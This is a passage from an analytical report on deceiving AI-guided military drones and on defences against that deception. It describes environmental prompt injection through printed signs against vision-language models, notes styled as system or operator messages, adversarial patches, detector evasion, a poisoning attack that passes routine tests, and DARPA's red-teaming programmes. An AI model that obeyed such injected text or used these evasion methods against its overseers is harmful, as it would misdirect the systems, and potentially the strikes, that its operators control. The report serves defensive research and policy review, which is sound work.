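Signs work on a different kind of software, the vision-language model. It takes a picture and a written request, called a prompt, and writes an answer. One component turns the picture into lists of numbers, and another does the same with the words of the prompt. A language model then processes both together:

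y = f_l( f_v(I), f_t(p) )

I is the picture, p is the prompt, f_v and f_t are the components that convert them, f_l is the language model, and y is the answer. These models can read text in a picture, so a sign in front of the camera can influence the answer much as a sentence in the prompt would. The formula does not distinguish the operator's orders from words that are part of the scene. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, note that text in the scene has no record of its source, and that the same words can be a useful warning or a trick.

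Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read. It is best known from web pages and documents, where hidden text can redirect a software agent. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls the version that uses signs "environmental indirect prompt injection".

### From simulated roofs to a robot car

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs on four tasks with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL, which anyone can download. They assumed an attacker who knows the task and the prompt and can query the model, but cannot see its internal workings. They used a computer search to find wording and colours that worked across many views of a scene. For the first three tasks, the table gives results on images not used in this search. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the answer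 the attacker wanted.

| Task | Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the safer of two roofs for landing | Simulated images | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Find a particular police car from the air | Simulated images | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Choose a driving action in traffic | Real street photographs, sign added digitally | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
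| Stop for an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Small robot car, printed sign | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Stop for an obstacle, sign beside it | Small robot car, printed sign | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The team flew the drone only in a simulator, where it always chose the safer roof when there was no sign and went to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with a sign. For the robot car, the researchers took pictures with its camera in different light and from different positions, and recorded the model's commands. The printed signs worked about as well as the digital ones, unlike most of the computed patterns that other teams have printed. Sign-makers design large letters to stay readable in print and at a distance.

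The effect on InternVL is less certain because the model often gave the wrong answer with no sign present, and in the driving task the margins of error with and without the sign overlap. The paper's introduction gives a top rate of 95.5% for the police car task, but no rate in its tables exceeds 92.5%.

In its written reasoning, GPT-4o identified the risk of hitting the obstacle if the car moved forward, but then treated the sign as an indication that it was safe to proceed. Adversarial patches, which target perception instead, were less successful. On a third model, a patch covering most of the landing area succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% of the whole image succeeded in 40%. The comparison is loose because the team did not test the patches on GPT-4o or InternVL.

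Chang and colleagues object that in tests like these, the model is given an open question, such as which action a vehicle should take, so the sign does not contradict an order from the user. A sign that labels a roof safe is then evidence, and the model's mistake is to trust the sign even though people are visible on the roof.

### When the sign contradicts an order

A later experiment tested signs that conflicted with explicit orders. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a robot arm's table with fruit, vegetables, three baskets and a printed note. They ordered three models to put a fruit in the blue basket, while the note directed them to something else. The models planned the movement, but the arm never carried it out. The notes were plain text on paper, and the researchers did not search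 for the colours that worked best.

A note's success rate is roughly the rate at which the model mentions the note in its reasoning, multiplied by the rate at which it complies after mentioning it. For GPT-4o, this is 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 27%. The last three columns give the success rate with each of three defences.

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies if it mentions it | Note succeeds | Prompt says to ignore text | Second check of the plan | Text masked |
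|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are much lower than GPT-4o's in the earlier experiment. The explicit order and the simpler notes probably each account for some of the difference. The average also depends heavily on which notes the team chose. Notes worded like ordinary labels never succeeded, whereas notes made to look like messages from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of cases on GPT-4o and Gemini. Gemini's failure rate rose to 41% when the order spelled out the whole sorting rule, apparently because the notes could then replace that rule.

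The 1,800 attack trials per model are also weaker evidence than 1,800 independent trials would be, because they repeat each of 180 combinations of note, order and table layout ten times, with settings that make a model's answers nearly identical.

### Newer models and filters

Masking all text stopped every attack on the robot arm's planner, but Samarakoon and colleagues warn that it would also prevent a robot from reading labels it needs. Chang and colleagues measured this drawback in software that edits pictures on request. A filter that removed any embedded instruction blocked all the misleading texts, but also all the helpful ones, such as a notice forbidding changes.

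Some newer models disregard helpful text even without a filter. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts and only 4% of the helpful ones, even though it could read them. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 5.5% of the misleading texts and 45% of the helpful ones. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that a model distinguishes helpful signs from misleading ones or that it disregards signs altogether.

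The team's own defence calls the model three times, first to list all the text in the picture, then to judge whether the text is a legitimate warning, and finally to make the plan. On the picture-editing software, this kept misleading texts below 6% and preserved at least 80% of the helpful ones. In a single demonstration, the researchers also recreated the rooftop attack with a Qwen model, which chose the crowded roof without the defence and a safe one with it. Three calls take longer than one, which hardly matters for a drone looking for a place to land but could matter for a Hornet, which has only 9 to 18 seconds between first marking a truck and reaching it.

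The models in both of these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Evidence about later ones comes mostly from software agents that meet injected text in their data, and it is mixed:

- *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an account of a public competition, reports that 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.
- *INFUSE* (2026) found no steady improvement with newer or more capable models. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of cases against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.
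- *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how developers trained GPT-5.6 on automatically generated injection attacks, which made it more robust as training went on.

Such training might also help against signs, but a model trained not to follow instructions in a document still has to follow some road signs. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested injected text on models for wearable devices and found that success depended on how well the text suited the scene.

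### Different errors, different repairs

The umbrella exploits the drone's use of box size to judge distance. The control program correctly calculates how to restore the size of the box, but the box no longer surrounds an object of the original height. Sensor fusion should work well here, because an independent measurement of distance would reveal the error.

A second sensor would help much less against a sign, because the words are really there and both cameras would record them. A defence has to make the model give those words less weight than the operator's order or the people on the roof. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and its mission. This is harder than recognising an attack, since an honest sign and a deceptive one can look identical.

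### What carries over to weapons

Neither team tested a military drone, and military drones may have rangefinders, radar, thermal cameras or limits on how they move. The umbrella would be a poor defence against an attack drone anyway. A drone in terminal guidance is supposed to reach its target, so shrinking the box would not make it miss. If its tracker locked onto a pattern on the side of a truck, it would still hit the truck. To make it miss, the opponent would have to move the box onto something else, as Jia and colleagues did with recorded video from driverless cars.

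The umbrella is a greater threat to a drone that watches from a distance, because the drone's owner could lose the drone and its software. Xie and colleagues list reverse engineering among the reasons to capture a drone instead of just breaking its lock on a target.

Distance makes this harder. The patterns worked well up to 20 m, and some had an effect at 30 to 40 m. The team cites a police drone with a zoom lens that can track a vehicle from 4.8 km. Even if such a lens let the tracker lock onto the pattern from far away, the drone would approach only in proportion to how much the pattern shrank the box. With the sizes in the example above, a drone watching from 1 km would stop at about 290 m, far outside the range of a net gun. To bring it within 9 m, the pattern would have to shrink the box to less than 1% of its normal height.

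Signs have no comparable effect on the detectors in most small attack drones. A detector such as YOLOv8 chooses from a fixed list of labels and takes no instructions, so it processes writing on a truck as just another visual pattern. Burbano and colleagues say that their attack is possible only because of vision-language models. The attack would matter for weapons if an army used such a model to find a target from a written description, as in the police car task, where lettering on a civilian car made the model report it as the police car. The same error in a weapon would direct the strike at a vehicle the opponent had chosen, which is worse for the army than a miss.

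A weapon that ignored all writing would avoid this error, but it would also ignore the word "ambulance" on a van or "press" on a jacket. If it relied on such words, soldiers could paint them on an armed truck. Chang and colleagues' judging step is meant to avoid both problems, but they tested it on picture editing, household tasks and a few robot demonstrations, not against opponents who had studied the defence.

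An operator who approves each target would probably find a sign addressed to the drone suspicious. This safeguard is weaker if the operator doesn't know the sign's language. In Burbano and colleagues' driving examples, signs in Chinese and Spanish also redirected GPT-4o.

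## DARPA's programmes to harden recognition against deception

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two programmes on the deception of machine learning. In February 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences (DARPA, 2019). GARD wound down in 2024, and anyone can download the software it produced. Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), began in 2025 and pays teams to attack military vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. None of SABER's results are public.

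### GARD and its test tools

In 2019 most defences protected a model only against attacks that their developers had chosen in advance. GARD was supposed to produce defences against broad categories of attack, along with a theory of why models are vulnerable. It was also meant to improve testing. According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers often measured robustness in simple ways that might have little to do with security. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the research teams under a four-year contract.

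The main test tool is Armory, a virtual platform on which researchers run a defence against known attacks in set scenarios. They can then change the scenario and check whether the defence still works (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD. The library includes attacks that mislead a trained model, poison its training data, copy the model or extract information about the data it learned from.

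GARD researchers also published APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches, so others could test detectors on real prints. Google Research contributed "test dummies", sample defences built on common ideas, for researchers to study and try to break.

A shared platform makes results comparable because two teams can run the same attack on their own defences. But library attacks are not designed for the specific defence under test. Unless the testers write a new attack for that defence, it can do well in Armory and still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

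### Training against the worst change

The best-established defence is adversarial training. In the simple version Alhajjar describes in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, developers add known attacks to the training set, much as RAND did with its radar reflectors. The opponent can respond with a different attack.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had the computer search for a new attack at every step of training. Their objective is

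min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a picture, y for its true label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all changes of at most ε per pixel. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of these maximum losses.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The software approximates it by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moving any pixel that passes the limit back to it. Madry and colleagues tried this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the accuracy of their larger network.

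| Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against the many-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained against the one-step attack looks almost perfect until somebody tries a better attack within the same limit, and then it gets every picture wrong. The network trained against the many-step attack is much more robust, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 7.9 percentage points below that of the ordinary one. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the opponent attacks. If q is the share of altered pictures, the two networks are equally accurate when

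7.9 × (1 − q) = 42.3 × q

which gives q ≈ 16%. If the opponent alters fewer pictures than that, the ordinary network makes fewer errors overall.

Adversarial training also takes more computing time. Madry and colleagues used seven attack steps for each training step. Each attack step takes about as long as an ordinary training step on the same pictures, so training takes roughly eight times as long. An army that can retrain a detector overnight would need more than a week, or eight times as many processors.

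Researchers have since improved the results with larger networks and far more training images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on the same kind of attack. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object.

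An attacker who knows about adversarial training can choose a change outside S. The limit of 8 brightness steps is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a white stripe on a dark green truck may change a pixel by 0.6, about twenty times the limit. Developers can enlarge S, but then they have to decide which paints, nets and patches to include, and finding the worst of them becomes harder.

*PBCAT* (2025) found that training on a broader set of attacks can help even against attacks outside that set. The detectors were trained against a combination of small patches and faint changes to the whole picture. Against one computed clothing texture not used in training, detection accuracy was 29.7% better than with earlier defences. That is encouraging for an army that cannot predict the next pattern, although those earlier defences were weak.

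### A guarantee smaller than one pixel

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack will fail, but randomised smoothing does for changes up to a certain size. The software adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, has the classifier label each copy, and uses the most frequent label.

The proof rests on the fact that a small change to the picture barely affects the collection of noisy copies. Most of the copies that the software could have made from the original could also have come from the altered picture. If the winning label gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up at most pB, no change smaller than

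R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can make another label win. The standard deviation σ is the strength of the noise. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching position on a normal bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

Suppose the noise has a strength of σ = 0.5, "truck" gets 90% of the votes and "bus" gets the other 10%. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

R limits the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel value from black to white is a change of 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one dead pixel in the camera.

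It does cover very faint changes spread over the picture, though not by much. The attack on the simple truck classifier, which changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02, has a length of 2, about three times the limit. For paint, take a truck that fills 740 pixels, as it might at 300 m, and stripes that change half of those pixels by 0.5. The length is

√(370 × 0.5²) ≈ 9.6

or fifteen times the limit. With the same 90% of the votes, the noise would need a strength of 7.5 to extend the guarantee that far. Noise more than seven times as strong as the difference between black and white would bury the truck completely. The smoothed classifier may still recognise a striped truck, but the guarantee provides no reason to expect it.

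Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and tested it on ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Their classifier labelled 49% of the photographs correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but reduces accuracy, which fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

They also used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each photograph. For video at 30 frames per second, that would take three million classifications a second, far more than the computer on a cheap drone could run. With only 100 copies, statistical uncertainty limits the certified radius to about 0.75 at σ = 0.5, even if every copy gets the same label.

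The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, which is rare among defences. It helps little in the field, because it covers only changes within a limit that a single brushstroke would exceed.

### Covering or erasing a patch

Other defences assume that an attacker can change only a small part of the picture, but can change it in any way. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented in 2021, places a blank mask over one part of the picture after another. The mask positions overlap so that at least one of them hides the whole altered patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives every masked picture the same label, the software accepts that label. If one masked picture gets a different label, the software adds a second mask to that picture at each position in turn. If the label stays the same throughout, this suggests that the first mask has hidden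 the patch, and the software accepts that label instead.

On the same 1,000 kinds of object, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly. For 62.1% of the photographs, the team could prove that no square patch covering 2% of the picture would change the correct label. The proof again holds even if the attacker knows the method. PatchCleanser needs less computation than smoothing, but with 36 mask positions the classifier still has to run at least 36 times for each frame.

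An opponent who knows the defence's assumptions can break them with a larger pattern or several patches. This is easy on a truck, because the paint covers the whole vehicle and a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the truck.

For detectors, researchers have tried to find the patch and erase it. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a second network to mark the pixels in a patch. Their software then extends the marked area to a full patch shape and blanks it out. This can remove false objects created by a patch, such as those on RAND's Jeep. Erasing helps less when the patch covers features the detector needs. In digital tests, Woo and Lee's roof patch did most of its damage by covering the roof, so even perfect erasing might recover only about 14 of the 50 lost points of mAP.

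The second network is also trained on examples, so it may overlook a computed pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage, such as the Fraunhofer team's Voronoi design. If developers train it to erase that design, it may also erase ordinary uniforms.

### Flagging what the model has not seen

A weapon might not need to recognise a striped truck if it could notice that the truck is unlike anything in its training data. The simplest method is to distrust labels with low confidence, but this fails when a model is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's missile program was. A better method compares the object with the training examples. Shortly before it chooses a label, a network reduces the picture to a list of numbers, z. The software calculates how far this list lies from the average list for trucks, μ:

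d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how much each feature varies among ordinary trucks and how the features vary together, so the same deviation counts for more in a feature that usually varies little. With a single feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average. If ordinary trucks average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a striped truck that scores 9 has a distance of 4, and software with a limit of 3 would flag it.

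The limit involves the same trade-off as a detection threshold. Suppose the software flags 80% of striped trucks and 5% of familiar vehicles (invented rates). On a road with 20 striped trucks and 980 other vehicles a day, it flags 16 of the trucks and 49 of the others. An analyst can easily look at 65 pictures a day, but a Hornet operator would have to judge each flagged vehicle in the seconds before the drone reached it.

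When a weapon flags an object as unfamiliar, what it does next matters as much as how often the flag is right. If it ignores the object, an opponent can hide a truck by making it look unfamiliar, for example with stripes. Ignoring unfamiliar objects makes more sense when the danger is a strike on the wrong object. If the weapon shows the object to a person instead, the stripes may draw attention to the truck. An inflatable tank causes a different problem, because a good one looks familiar and raises no flag.

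In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. An attacker who knows the method searches for a change that misleads the classifier without triggering the detector. The same approach worked in the umbrella tests of 2025, where patterns computed to evade one check on a drone's tracker almost never triggered it.

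Finding unfamiliar images is also easier than explaining them. In 2026, a developer who relied on the Dutch tool's descriptions of poor-quality pictures would have collected the wrong training images.

### Defences that only block the standard attack

Some defences appear to work because they disrupt the attacker's calculation without making the model more robust. For example, if the software rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The gradient is then zero, so the fast gradient sign method gives the attacker no direction in which to change the picture. Harmful changes still exist, and the attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding when calculating the gradient, then checking the altered picture with the rounding back in place.

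In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for this weakness in nine new defences from a leading conference. They found it in seven, and broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more defences, even though most of the developers had tried to test them against an informed attacker.

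The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences against harmful or injected instructions and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against attackers who did not adapt to the defence, and an army at war would adapt.

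### Where GARD's work went

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the programme had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both printed patterns and noise added to sensor data. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon and could adapt them for military purposes. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

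Turek gave no figure for how well the defences worked, and no weapon is publicly known to use them. A defence can also be "state of the art" and still fail against half of all attacks, as Madry and colleagues' defence did when it was new. GARD's clearest public success is its tools, which let others check claims about how well a defence works.

A year later, DARPA acknowledged on the web page for its new programme, SABER, that the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings.

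### Attacking the whole system

DARPA first announced SABER on 29 January 2025, according to *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (Sherman, 2025). It opened the competition for contracts on 12 March. The programme's main product is supposed to be a red team, a group that imitates an enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model, so their findings might not hold in a military operation.

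DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve. RAND's Jeep experiment supports that view for printed patches. But laboratory work usually examines one kind of attack at a time, and an enemy who combines several might achieve more than any of them would alone.

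SABER lets its red team combine attacks. The team starts without passwords, model weights or hidden access to the sensors. It can break into the system to alter the weights, or to steal them and use them to compute an adversarial patch. It can also jam or mislead sensors, but it is not allowed to take over the steering, because that would bypass the AI. In AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had neglected the sensors, data links and training data around it.

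In one of the solicitation's examples, an attacker gets into the store of training data and changes it so that the model performs badly in one particular environment but still does well on test ranges. The system would pass every routine test, so testers would find this attack especially hard to notice.

The plan has two exercises of nine months each:

- The red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. The vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar and radar, which makes this partly a test of sensor fusion.
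- It then tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. These will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras, so the results should be more relevant to cheap attack drones.

Each exercise includes experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing techniques in the first experiment, to establish a baseline, and adds newly developed ones later. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models, so the exercises will not cover attacks that use written signs to redirect a drone.

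### How SABER scores an attack

Slides for prospective contractors by Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, define the red team's effectiveness as

1 / ( θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C )

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights θ add up to one. Effectiveness rises as the attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less. The aim is to raise effectiveness by 40% between the first and last experiment.

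Suppose the three weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed, and T and C are both 0.8. The sum in the denominator is then 0.7 and the effectiveness is 1.43. If the red team learns to stop the vehicle completely at the same cost and in the same time, effectiveness rises by only 31%, to 1.88. If it instead halves the time and cost without doing more damage, effectiveness rises by 62%. A team could therefore exceed the target without finding a more serious weakness. That may still be important, since an enemy can repeat a cheap attack, but a commander would need to see the three values separately.

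The slides also call the inverse of effectiveness a proxy for security risk. The inverse is larger when an attack is harder to carry out, so it would be a better measure of safety than of risk.

### SABER in late 2026

Companies had to submit proposals by 6 May 2025, but the known awards date from 2026, later than the original timetable suggested. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a copy of the official notice, records a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin on 1 February. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). On 4 May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

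DARPA has not published a start date for the programme, which is to last 24 months and begin with four months of preparation. If it started in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. By December 2026 the red team would have finished three of the four ground-vehicle experiments and none of the drone experiments. Kitware's announcement, the latest public sign of progress, describes tests still to come.

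Bastian's slides show that parts of the programme are classified, so some results may never become public. A useful method could still spread within the government, because the partners include the Pentagon's testing office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

### What a test has to specify

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that tests under normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves when an opponent interferes. The white paper recommends software that searches simulations for situations where a system fails, because this is much cheaper than finding them in the field. It describes testing against jamming, false signals and the loss of sensors as the next step. A simulation can miss the effects of printing and glare, so it is better for finding weaknesses than for ruling them out.

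To interpret any result, readers need to know what the opponent knew. An opponent may have seen only photographs of the drone, downloaded a similar free detector, captured a working drone, or obtained the detector's weights and a description of every defence. Testing a defence against the best-informed opponent is safest, because a defence that withstands that opponent should also withstand the others. SABER's red team begins with much less information, which makes its tests more realistic for a new weapon. Once an enemy has captured a few drones and copied their software, a good result against an uninformed opponent is little evidence that the defence will still work.

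The opponent's budget includes money, computing time and the number of tries. The same defence can pass a test that allows ten queries to the model and fail one that allows 10,000. Testers should also report what the cheapest successful attack cost, since a net or a can of paint may work better than a computed pattern that takes weeks to prepare.

A defence looks strongest before its opponent has had time to adapt, so testers should let the red team study it, change the attack and try again, then let the developers revise the defence in response. SABER's experiments are two or three months apart. Both sides in Ukraine may change their methods faster than that, so the record should show how long each repair took and how long it kept working.

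The physical conditions include distance, viewing angle, light, weather, camera quality and the number of independent approaches. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, testers need to see it fail on 59 independent approaches in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. Frames from one video aren't independent, so 59 of them don't count as 59 approaches.

A useful test record for a Hornet-like drone would describe the attempt to fool it and the conditions of the test. In an invented example, a team with a captured drone, $20,000 and 14 days painted two trucks, and the drone made 59 separate approaches from 300 to 500 m in sunshine, rain and dusk. The record would give the share of approaches in which the software found each painted truck and an unpainted one, and note whether an operator was watching. It would also include how often the drone picked out a civilian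 vehicle, because developers can make a detector find more painted trucks by letting it accept almost any wheeled vehicle.

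## Rules for deploying weapons that an opponent can deceive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, already requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Neither the directive nor the international law of war sets a maximum error rate, so commanders and lawyers have to judge what is acceptable, usually before they know how the enemy will try to deceive the weapon.

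### What the directive requires

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further input once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A Hornet would therefore be semi-autonomous if its operator had picked out a truck, but autonomous if its crew had sent it to find and strike any military truck on a road.

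Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version of the policy did not require a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version did not add that requirement. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the road and hour of an attack, but could not account for paint that the enemy applied afterwards.

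The directive lists decoys, spoofing and jamming among the causes of failure. It mainly addresses "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. Programmes must reduce this risk to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. By this standard, a false positive is a more serious error than a false negative. A drone that dives into a bus has made an unintended engagement, while one that flies past a striped truck has failed without engaging anyone.

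Developers must also show that they can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. Once the weapon is in service, someone must monitor it for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get the operator's input. These requirements apply to semi-autonomous weapons too.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming materiel under an operator's supervision. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons assumes that the operator, not the software, selects the target. An enemy's deception can succeed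 against a weapon that never needed senior approval if the software marks a civilian lorry as military and a hurried operator clicks on it.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought the 2023 revision of the directive clarified the procedure without adding major limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the reviews are, or whether reviewers have ever asked for a test with painted trucks.

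### The revision ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. No new version was publicly known by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it.

The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could loosen the rules, but also to test AI systems rigorously, which could tighten them. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this would require testers to measure how well a weapon performs under distribution shift, which an ordinary test on familiar images does not measure.

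Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline. The United States could lose the use of bases or airspace in an allied country after an accident with an autonomous weapon, so an adversary has a motive to cause one by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". The adversary would be using deception to cause an accident rather than to protect a target such as a truck, and would choose the victims for their political effect.

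In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules for its annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, which could help the armed services notice a new trick sooner. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, would check performance against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The committee otherwise supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

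The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned weapons, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If it succeeds, reviewers will have more weapons to examine and less time for each.

### Article 36 and the duty to verify targets

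Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, a state party that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but its directive requires a legal review of every new or modified autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Article 36 does not prescribe a test method or require outside inspection, and states do not have to publish their findings.

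Reviewers must consider the rules that will apply when soldiers use the weapon. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Article 57's duty of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be. If in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian. A confidence score is a poor measure of doubt. The Air Force missile program was usually wrong but highly confident, so a weapon that relied on such a score would have indicated hardly any doubt.

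A weapon that is lawful in general can still be unlawful to use in a particular place. A drone that strikes anything shaped like a truck might be acceptable over a closed military road but indiscriminate over a public one. Legal reviewers can approve the first use and forbid the second, but their review cannot replace the commander's decision, because the duty to verify targets applies to each attack.

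It would be odd to excuse states from considering deception just because they need not foresee every way a soldier might misuse a weapon. Facing an enemy who paints trucks or sets out decoys is part of the normal use of a weapon in war, and the protocol lists camouflage and decoys as lawful methods.

### What reviewers can certify when software changes every week

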